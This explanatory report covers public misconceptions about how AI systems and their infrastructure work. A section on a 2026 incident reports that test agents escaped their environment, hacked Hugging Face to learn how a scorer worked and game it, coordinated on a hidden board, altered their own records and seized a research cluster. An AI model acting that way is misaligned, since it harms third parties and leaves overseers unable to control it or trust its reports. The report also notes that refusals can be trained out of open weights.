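# Public beliefs about AI danger and how computing infrastructure actually works

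## What an AI system and the internet are made of

An AI system consists of very large files, which companies copy onto many servers in many buildings. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which carry questions to those servers and answers back. Beliefs that people outside the field hold about the harm AI might do, and whether anyone could stop it, nearly always include some picture of this equipment. For example, someone who says that engineers can always pull the plug is picturing a machine on a cord, while fear that an AI will escape into the internet usually comes from picturing the internet as a single place with room to hide in it.

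In cognitive science, a *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to predict what an action will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman watched people do arithmetic on pocket calculators and found that their models were incomplete and usually wrong on technical points, but adequate for everyday use. The users pressed the clear key several times on every calculator, even types that didn't need clearing, because following one rule for all of them meant they didn't have to remember which ones did.

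A *folk theory* is an informal, often partial explanation of a technology, which people pick up from everyday experience and from one another. For example, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents for *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* and estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans think of a thermostat as a valve, with a higher setting making the heat come faster. One man compared the dial to a gas pedal and said he might turn it up high to get warm fast. In fact, the thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace runs at a constant rate, so turning the dial far past the desired temperature does not warm the room any sooner. Kempton thought the valve theory might work quite well day to day, which is presumably why people keep it.

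Everyday use corrects a wrong idea about how something works only when the idea leads to a wrong prediction. Almost nobody has had to shut down an AI service, so a wrong idea of how that would go can last indefinitely. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not the person giving it. A slogan like "glorified autocomplete" becomes a folk theory when people use it as a full account of what these systems are.

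### From the phone to the data center

Suppose someone uses a phone to ask a chatbot how long to boil an egg. The app combines the question with any earlier messages in the conversation, and often with company instructions that the user never sees. The phone then looks up the service in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and opens an encrypted connection.

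*A Day in the Life of a Prompt*, a July 2026 paper from the network equipment maker Cisco, traces the route from there. The request travels through the user's internet provider and the long-distance backbone. It may also pass through an edge network such as Cloudflare, whose machines sit close to users and handle traffic for other companies. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems, and no central office directs the message's route.

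Next, a gateway checks the user's account and usage limits, and routing software picks a model, a region and a cluster of servers. The request enters a data center, a building full of servers with its own cooling, network links and backup power. A server there cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Scheduling software then holds the question and groups it with others, because the chips are expensive and processing questions in batches lowers the cost of each. If the server is full or does not hold the right model, it forwards the request to another. The model runs mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. A large model may need several GPUs, sometimes in several servers, to produce one answer.

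In Cisco's worked example, the answer begins about 350 milliseconds after the question: 120 in the queue, 10 for cutting the text into tokens, 180 for processing the question on the GPUs and 40 on the network. The figures are illustrative, but Cisco has an interest in making networks look important, so it probably hasn't understated the network's share. In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI services and saw a matching traffic pattern. After a handshake and the upload of the question, almost no data moved for a long time, and then the response arrived.

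No fixed computer answers the questions people send to an AI service. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning such services, describes a large deployment as many running copies of a model behind a shared routing layer. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company offers its Claude models through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and runs them on three kinds of chip. Two people who ask Claude a question at the same moment may get their answers from different buildings.

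### Inside the model

The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" to illustrate how training sets the weights. Early in training, the model's guesses at the missing word are close to random. Training software adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, across millions of sentences, until plausible words such as "right", "around" and "back" score higher than the rest.

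A finished model writes in the same way. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which Cisco says has between 30,000 and 200,000 entries. After "Boil it for", for example, "six" and "about" might have high probabilities. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The loop ends when the model produces an end-of-message marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Because of the randomness, the same question can yield different answers even if the model hasn't changed.

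The chips process the question's tokens all at once and the answer's tokens one by one. Each new token requires another pass through the weights in the chip's memory, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) explains. Cisco turns this into a simple formula for the length of the wait:

total time ≈ time to first token + (N − 1) × time per further token,

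where N is the number of tokens in the answer. At 350 milliseconds for the first token and 24 for each one after it, roughly Cisco's figure for the model Claude Opus 4.6, an answer of 300 tokens takes about seven and a half seconds. Each conversation also occupies physical memory while it runs. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the intermediate results for a single prompt of 4,096 tokens fill 512 mebibytes, and memory of this sort limits how many requests one GPU can serve at once.

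The computation for an answer stops when the answer is complete. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that when people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, nobody at the other end waits for their next message or misses them. Each reply is a new computation over the available text, but replies come fast enough to feel like one continuous conversation. Even when a good-morning message seems unprompted, the AI did not decide to start a conversation.

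A model's weights contain some of its training text, but the model can't reliably reproduce that text on request. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the sentences they learn from. Lin agrees that most output recombines patterns from many sources but adds that models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially famous ones.

### Training and serving

Training produces the weights, and serving means running the finished model to answer requests. The two differ greatly in scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage refines the model by adjusting the same weights, using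 selected examples and feedback that rewards good answers.

Then the developer freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that the deployed models learn nothing from their conversations. The belief that "it doesn't learn from my chats" is therefore true of the model in use, but the company may still save those chats and use them to train a later version.

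Producing one answer takes far less computing than training the model. Nguyen and colleagues ran a compressed version of Qwen 3.5, a model with about 122 billion weights, on a single NVIDIA DGX Spark, which fits on a desk. They could do this because Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run them on their own hardware. Serving millions of people, however, fills data centers, and newer "reasoning" models need even more computing because they generate long intermediate working before they answer.

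This difference matters when people discuss shutting AI down. Halting a training run leaves finished models in service. Switching off a company's servers stops its service but doesn't erase copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

### What the product adds, and what makes an agent

The *International AI Safety Report* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a product, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and connections to other applications. In each run, the model works only on the text, images or audio that the product supplies. Engineers call this material the context, and a model's context window is the maximum amount it can take.

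People easily confuse the two when they think about memory. Lin distinguishes three places that can hold information: the weights, which stay the same during use; the context, which lasts only as long as the product keeps including it; and outside storage, such as logs and user profiles. If a chatbot brings up a nut allergy the user mentioned last month, the product probably saved a note in a database and pasted it into the new prompt, leaving the weights unchanged.

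Adding tools can change what a system can do, even if the model stays the same. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects an existing model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone judging what "the AI" can do, including what harm it can do, therefore has to specify what the model has access to.

An *agent* is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal. People have long argued over the word, but the software developer Simon Willison thinks that AI engineers may finally have settled on a usable meaning, and it is close to the one in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind this section has described.)

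*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An ordinary program on the user's computer sends the user's request to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a smaller case, in which one human request for code led to 24 further prompts over 900 seconds.

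Long tasks exceed the context window, so developers have the agent write notes to a file. Anthropic reports that when Claude played the video game Pokémon, it kept tallies and maps over thousands of steps and continued from its notes after each context reset. A file of notes and a loop that feeds it back to a model with unchanging weights are about as close as an AI system comes to being a continuing agent.

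Such an agent runs in more than one place. With Codex, the loop runs on the user's computer and the model usually runs in a data center. If the connection between them is cut, the agent can't get its next step, but any files it has changed stay changed. But the model's address is a setting, so the user can connect the same loop to any other service that accepts the same kind of request.

### What counts as a misconception

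Lin calls a claim a misconception when it blurs a real distinction, such as the one between a model and a product, and so leads to a wrong conclusion about the system. This report uses *misconception* in a similarly narrow sense, to mean a mistaken belief about machinery that someone could check. Examples are "ChatGPT runs on one computer" and "the model rewrites itself as I talk to it". "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" is a judgment about how large a risk is, and people who know the machinery equally well disagree about it. Someone can have a sound view of the risk and misunderstand the equipment, or the reverse.

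The line between checkable beliefs about the machinery and judgments about risk is not always clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, companies disclose little about how they build and safeguard their most advanced models, so outsiders cannot check every belief about how those models work. Such beliefs can also influence how dangerous people think AI is. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Experienced users saw an error and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting of its own will and became more afraid of AI in general.

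Two opposite errors about stopping AI are common. Some people think a single switch stops everything, while others think nothing can be stopped because AI is "in the cloud" or "everywhere".

OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* names the outside companies that handle data for its business customers and for developers who build on its models. As of July 2026, it listed Cloudflare as processing data at whichever of its data centers was nearest to the user, and Microsoft as providing cloud infrastructure in 23 countries, so no single building holds the service. But only six companies on the list provide cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. All of them have addresses, managers and contracts with OpenAI. Nobody could draw up such a list for an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them.

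## Where people get their picture of AI danger

Most people get their picture of dangerous AI from films, from the human-sounding words that experts and journalists use to describe it, and from news stories about machines that got out of control. Hardly anyone visits a data center or reads a list of OpenAI's suppliers. These sources often exaggerate, but the 2026 news story that sounded most like a film turned out to be true, and the events were worse than first reported.

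### Films

A screenwriter has to put the machine somewhere, give it a motive and let somebody try to stop it. Some well-known films solved the problem like this:

| Film | Where the machine is | Its motive | How people try to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Sealed inside a mountain, with its own reactor | To prevent war, by ruling everyone | They try to overload it and secretly disarm its missiles; both attempts fail |
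| *WarGames* (1983) | A military bunker, which a teenager reaches by telephone | To win a war game that it doesn't tell apart from a real war | They can't switch it off, because the missile silos would take that for an attack; games of tic-tac-toe teach it that nobody can win |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | A military defense network called Skynet | To survive, after its operators try to pull the plug | They destroy the research that would lead to it |
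| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Ordinary computers everywhere | To survive and wipe out humanity | They look for its central core and find that it has none |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Networks all over the world, with its original source code in a sunken submarine | To outlast a nuclear war that it plans to start | They recover the code, use it to poison the AI and trap it on a single storage drive |

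In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer fills one mountain. By *Terminator 3*, Skynet is everywhere, and the heroes who break into a bunker to destroy it find only a fallout shelter. Films have therefore supplied images for both common errors about stopping AI, the belief that one switch would turn it off and the belief that nobody can. The last two *Mission: Impossible* films combine these errors, since the AI is all over the internet and yet one object on the seabed is enough to beat it. None of these plots involves a company that runs many copies of a model on rented servers and could stop doing so.

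Films have reached people with power. In *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how President Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked the country's top general whether something like it could really happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and a presidential directive on computer security followed in 1984. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that President Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David before signing an executive order on AI, and that a senior aide thought the film gave him more to worry about. In Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), President Trump describes how people would deal with a robot they disliked: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." The article says no actual red button exists. The link between film and policy is clear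 only in Reagan's case, since Biden's staff were working on the order anyway and Trump may not have taken his idea from a film.

Despite the fame of these films, evidence about the wider public is limited. In *"Scary Robots"*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK how they felt about eight familiar stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening, including one in which machines rise up. Only one story, in which AI makes life easier, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey is dated, because it was done before chatbots were widely used. It also didn't measure where people had come across the stories or whether a film had changed their minds.

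Young and Carpenter (2018) came closer to testing that in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, a US survey experiment on "killer robots". People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, though this could be because worried people like such films. Reminding heavy viewers of popular culture before asking for their opinion increased their opposition further, which is harder to explain that way.

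Fiction can also make people less anxious. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less afraid of robots. Recalling sympathetic and human-looking robots was associated with warmer attitudes. These findings are also only correlations, but they count against the idea that Hollywood simply frightens people.

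These researchers measured people's feelings and policy opinions, but none of them asked people where they thought the machine was or how they would stop it. Films probably shape those beliefs, because most people have had little else to go on.

### The words people use for AI

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to something that is not human. It is hard to avoid when writing about AI because a sentence like "The model wants to finish the task" is shorter than any accurate version. Both researchers and journalists write this way. Lin, who reviewed this work, reports that such language has become more common in computer science papers and that news coverage of the papers amplifies it.

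Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure the wording and published it as *AnthroScore*. They take a sentence about a model, blank out the words "the model", and have a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap:

score = log (probability of "he", "she" and the like ÷ probability of "it" and the like).

A score of zero means a person and a thing would fit the sentence equally well. "The model struggles to understand sarcasm" would score higher than "We stored the model on a laptop". Scores rose steadily over 15 years of research papers, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. The method measures only how human a sentence makes the system sound, so it can't show whether readers believed the system had a mind.

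*How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. After the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger.

The public's own comparisons are mostly friendlier. *From Tools to Thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over 12 months, sorted them into 20 common types, and rated how human and how warm each made AI sound. On the whole, people pictured AI as warm and competent, and during the year the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. The metaphors and these ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who picture AI as a mind can therefore come to like it as easily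 as fear it, and journalists who write about danger may be addressing readers who think of AI as a helper.

None of this shows whether the words change what people believe or merely reflect it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how language models learn from data. But one presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All participants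 then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

| What people rated (1 to 7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

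Across all 40 capacities, the 95% confidence interval was 2.61 to 2.91 in the companion group and 2.32 to 2.49 among the others, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

The difference is only about a third of a point, though, and even people who had just heard that a language model could be a companion mostly denied that it had emotions. They also didn't trust it more. Trust in the model's answers was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, compared with 4.31 after the companion video. People who had learned how the machinery works felt more positive about language models (4.98) than people who had seen no video (4.48).

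In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. Participants also answered eight factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted themselves. Whichever video they had seen, people gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time. When Theta contradicted itself, however, viewers of the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Using Theta also lowered people's ratings of the cognitive capacities of language models. Viewers of the companion video who had already answered the questions gave a rating of 5.41, while those who hadn't yet done so gave 5.83.

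A few minutes of framing can change how much of a mind people see in a system, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it overall. Chen and colleagues measured the effect immediately after a single message, and they didn't ask about danger. Believing that a chatbot has intentions might make it easier to believe that those intentions could be bad, but this is a guess.

### Facebook's bargaining chatbots

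News stories make claims about particular events, which can be checked against the record. In 2017 Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on teaching chatbots to negotiate. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls that each valued differently. The bots first learned from conversations between people, then practiced against each other and earned points for good deals. The scoring didn't reward proper English. When both bots kept adjusting during practice, their messages became repetitive, and one bot's remark about balls ended in "to me" over and over. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they kept one of the two fixed, which held the conversation close to English.

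Some weeks later, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented a secret language, and some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, publicly objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. Researchers routinely stop and restart programs like this.

The bots did send odd messages, and the engineers did decide to change the setup. The newspapers added a motive for the bots and an emergency for the engineers, both standard parts of a film plot. The story would have been much harder to write if readers had known that the "AI" was a small bargaining program with access only to a list of hats and balls.

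### Moltbook

The story of a secret AI language returned nine years later with Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, which opened on January 28, 2026. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. In their posts, they debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to be working out a private language. Screenshots spread quickly. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI advances beyond human control.

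The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* counted about 17,000 humans behind an advertised 1.5 million agents. Anyone who found the open database could post as any agent. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quoted *MIT Technology Review*'s verdict of "more puppetry than autonomy".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of the agents' activity on Moltbook was directed by people. The software behind most of the agents runs them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent should post at regular intervals unless its owner keeps stepping in. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. It is close to 0 for an account that posts every four hours, give or take some minutes, and above 1 for an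 account that posts three times in a quarter of an hour and then not until the evening.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). Li then looked for the first account to post each of six viral themes, and none was clearly autonomous. The phrase "my human", which many readers found eerie, came from the site's own instructions to agents. Hostile manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. The evidence on the secret language was mixed, and Li left the question open.

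These figures are rougher than they look. An account may post irregularly for technical reasons, and a perfectly regular one may be following a personality that its owner wrote. Li also uses the outage to confirm the method but gives conflicting explanations of it. Li writes in one passage that human-run accounts came back first because the others had to wait for their owners to notice, and in another that the scheduled accounts came back first because they needed no help. The broad conclusion that people were behind most of the famous posts doesn't rest on the outage alone, since Wiz had reached a similar view from the database.

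But tens of thousands of language model agents really were reading and answering one another on Moltbook, and Li warns against dismissing it all as fabrication. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 of the agents over a month, found that they posted more after other accounts had upvoted them and that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. The agents seldom let a quarrel escalate, however, and usually stopped replying. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes the conversations of the first few days as shallow and full of repeated templates, and its author could not verify which posts came from agents.

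Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Stewart nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that agents able to act on their own were "not science fiction".

### The Hugging Face incident

Less than six months later, a much more serious case proved Stewart right. The company Hugging Face hosts more than a million AI models and datasets for other people to use. On July 16, 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion into its systems "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack to anyone, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). In the comments below the disclosure, one reader called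 it the plot of *Terminator 2*, and another replied, "Terminator 3, but yeah."

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and stopped it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

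Many headlines made the OpenAI hacking event sound like a film. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* is typical. ndurner collected others in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, including "AI breaks out and hacks another company's platform" from the Austrian broadcaster ORF. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the coverage abysmal.

The most important error in the first reports came from OpenAI, and it made the agents look less alarming than they were. In July the company said the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, and most journalists repeated this. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had asked to investigate, published a different account. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. According to Forlini,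 they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass those answers off as honest. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also altered records of what they had done. Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI’s rogue-agent incident* adds that a later group of agents found the same board and then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

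Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes replies from readers who dismissed the incident. Some called it a marketing stunt, some said a program without intentions is nothing to worry about, and others said the models were only acting out the science fiction in their training data. The columnist, who discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, answers that a company whose servers are under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient. The marketing theory also fits badly with the order of events, because the victim described an autonomous attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

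More careful critics accepted the facts but objected to how OpenAI presented them. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the announcement a masterclass in branding that underplayed how serious the matter was. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) calls this kind of announcement "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for warnings about a technology that also advertise its power. Klonick argues that OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, built a leaky test environment and then told a story about an unstoppable machine, and that two members of Congress took that story at face value when they introduced a kill switch bill the next day. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, also blamed OpenAI's sloppiness and saw no rogue agent, because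 the test required hacking.

The August reports support the charge of sloppiness. OpenAI's monitoring failed, and the company admitted that it could have responded faster to some early signals. But Newport and Klonick both wrote before those reports came out. Also, nobody had asked the agents to falsify their records or organize a cover-up. Negligence by the company and unwanted behavior by the models are compatible explanations, and there is good evidence for both.

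"Rogue" fits in the sense Axios uses, which is AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals that people didn't intend, but not if it suggests hatred of humanity. The agents were after a test score, which makes *WarGames* a better comparison than either *Terminator* film. "Breaks out" is misleading if it makes people picture a model leaving the building. OpenAI says the models reached outward from its own research machines and that it later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased one. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fast Company Middle East said the cluster that the later agents took over had no access to the weights.

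## What people think chatbots and the internet are

Americans are now more likely to think of a chatbot than a robot when they think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 5,119 American adults for the "first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". About three in ten named chatbots in general or a brand such as ChatGPT. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey in February, also lists images and videos at 7%, language models and other generative AI at 6%, the internet or technology in general at 4%, and search engines at 3%.

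Fewer than one in 200 respondents named AI agents, although Moltbook had opened less than three weeks before the survey began. The Hugging Face break-in happened five months after the survey.

A quarter of the British people whom Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed thought AI meant robots. They were answering a different question in a different country, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer people now picture AI as a film robot. Naming ChatGPT also shows only that someone knows the product, not what they think produces its replies.

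### What happens when someone asks a question

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI, including how chatbots work. They weighted the answers to match the national population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. Searchlight's own write-up was mostly about attitudes to AI, but it also published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's website, goes through the questions about how chatbots work.

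One question was about what the AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt:

| What people thought the AI was doing | Share |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" (correct) | 28% |

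The 28% who chose the correct answer are barely more than the 25% expected if people had picked at random from the four options. Nearly half chose the same wrong answer, so they weren't picking at random. The wording may have put some people off the correct answer. "Guessing" sounds like an insult, and someone who finds a chatbot reliable might reject it for that reason alone.

People did much better when Searchlight asked what chatbots do. 86% said that they write and answer questions with text, while 5% thought they mainly play video games, 5% that they control robots and 4% that they manage spreadsheets. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said that the systems "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". A third believed that programmers had written rules for writing, and 23% believed that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

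Answers to the question about learning varied with age and experience. Older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules, which fairly describes most software they would have used earlier in life. Gen Z, born from the late 1990s on, was the most likely to answer correctly, and college graduates and frequent AI users also did better than others.

Regular chatbot users' responses to the question about what happens during an answer were almost exactly the same as everyone else's, with 27% right and 44% choosing the database. The reason may be the same as for Kempton's thermostat owners, whose theory worked well enough in daily use. Someone who believes in the database types a question and gets a plausible answer, as they expected. The theory can't explain how a chatbot writes a limerick about your neighbor's cat, which no database is likely to contain, but few people wonder where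 the limerick came from. People can also be good at using chatbots without knowing how they work, so confidence doesn't show understanding. In the Pew survey, 37% of chatbot users were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one.

The database theory wrongly implies that a chatbot can give an invented fact only if that fact was already in the database, so people who hold the theory have little reason to check whether what the chatbot describes exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers told the court that he hadn't thought the site could fabricate cases. When Searchlight asked what AI "hallucination" means, about half of the respondents (51%) knew that it means making things up, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many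 questions had overwhelmed the system. Users again did no better than people who never use the tools (49% against 52%).

Thinking of ChatGPT as a database probably also affects what sort of harm people expect. Someone who sees it as a very good library catalog might worry about wrong entries or stolen records, but would find it hard to see how it could break into another company's servers. This is a guess, because the analysis on Mishra's site doesn't compare people's answers with their fears. Searchlight's data include attitudes to AI, so someone could check.

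### Chatbots that do look things up

The 45% are less wrong than they would have been in 2022, because many chatbots now search the web. When a user asks about yesterday's election, the product may send a query to a search engine, collect several pages and paste their text into the context. The model then writes an answer from that text. According to Pew Research Center, 86% of people who use chatbots use them to search for information, and 60% of all adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone whose main experience of AI is these summaries has good reason to think it looks things up.

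Searching also makes a large difference to the answers. In one test that Lin describes, adding search results to the prompt improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6% to 49.0% without changing the model.

Even then, "looking up the exact answer" is only partly right. The product finds the pages, but the model still generates the sentences one token at a time, and it can misreport a page that is in its context. Whether a search happens at all depends on the product, its settings and the question.

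People run into trouble when they assume a chatbot can search the web and it can't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which people asked a chatbot for help with code, looking for signs that they had misunderstood what it could do. The most common sign by far, found in 221 conversations, was a request that assumed the model could read a live web page. Some users pasted in links to documentation and told the model to read them carefully, but it had no way to open them. Others gave the address of a dataset and asked for a program to analyze it, so the model had to guess the column names. In such cases, the model typically wrote code that looked fine but relied on invented details, instead of reporting the problem.

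These users were programming or trying to, so they probably knew more about computers than most of Searchlight's respondents. It is more useful to ask whether a chatbot searched the web for a particular answer than whether it searches in general, and several products show this by listing the pages they used.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Searchlight's wrong answers are mostly mistakes by people who haven't thought much about the subject. Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* deals with mistakes that well-informed people make too, including researchers and the publishers of scientific journals. Lin's claim is that each one begins with a real feature of the technology and treats it as the whole story:

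| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Models learn by predicting the next token | With tools and a loop around it, a predictor can carry out tasks |
| It gives the average of the internet | Training favors common patterns | The model learns rare patterns too, and blandness mostly comes from how companies set up their products |
| It just memorizes its training data | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
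| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The product may keep notes and logs elsewhere |
| Safety training is a filter over a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models can do a great deal without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is different from having wishes |

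The table relies on four distinctions that people tend to miss. What a model was trained to do differs from what the finished product can do. The range of things the model might write differs from the one answer someone saw. The model's weights, its context and the product's storage are separate kinds of memory. Being able to do a task is different from wanting to do it.

Lin gathers these misconceptions from slogans, policies and earlier research, and doesn't count how many people hold each one. The Searchlight survey gives some idea of how common the belief about memorized data is. Lin describes that belief as treating the model like a giant lookup table, which is very close to the answer 45% of Americans chose in the survey.

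The belief about safety training is the one most directly relevant to control. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that avoids politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Part of the censorship comes from filters in the official app, which interrupt or overwrite an answer while the user is reading it. The rest is in the weights, because the developers trained the model to refuse or to give the party line. Anyone who runs the weights at home avoids the filters but still gets the refusals. Outside groups retrained the model on uncensored answers or edited the weights, producing versions that discuss those subjects and keep most of their other abilities.

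Some of a model's good behavior can be removed while the rest remains. The techniques that removed political censorship could presumably also remove a refusal to help with a weapon.

### "Just autocomplete"

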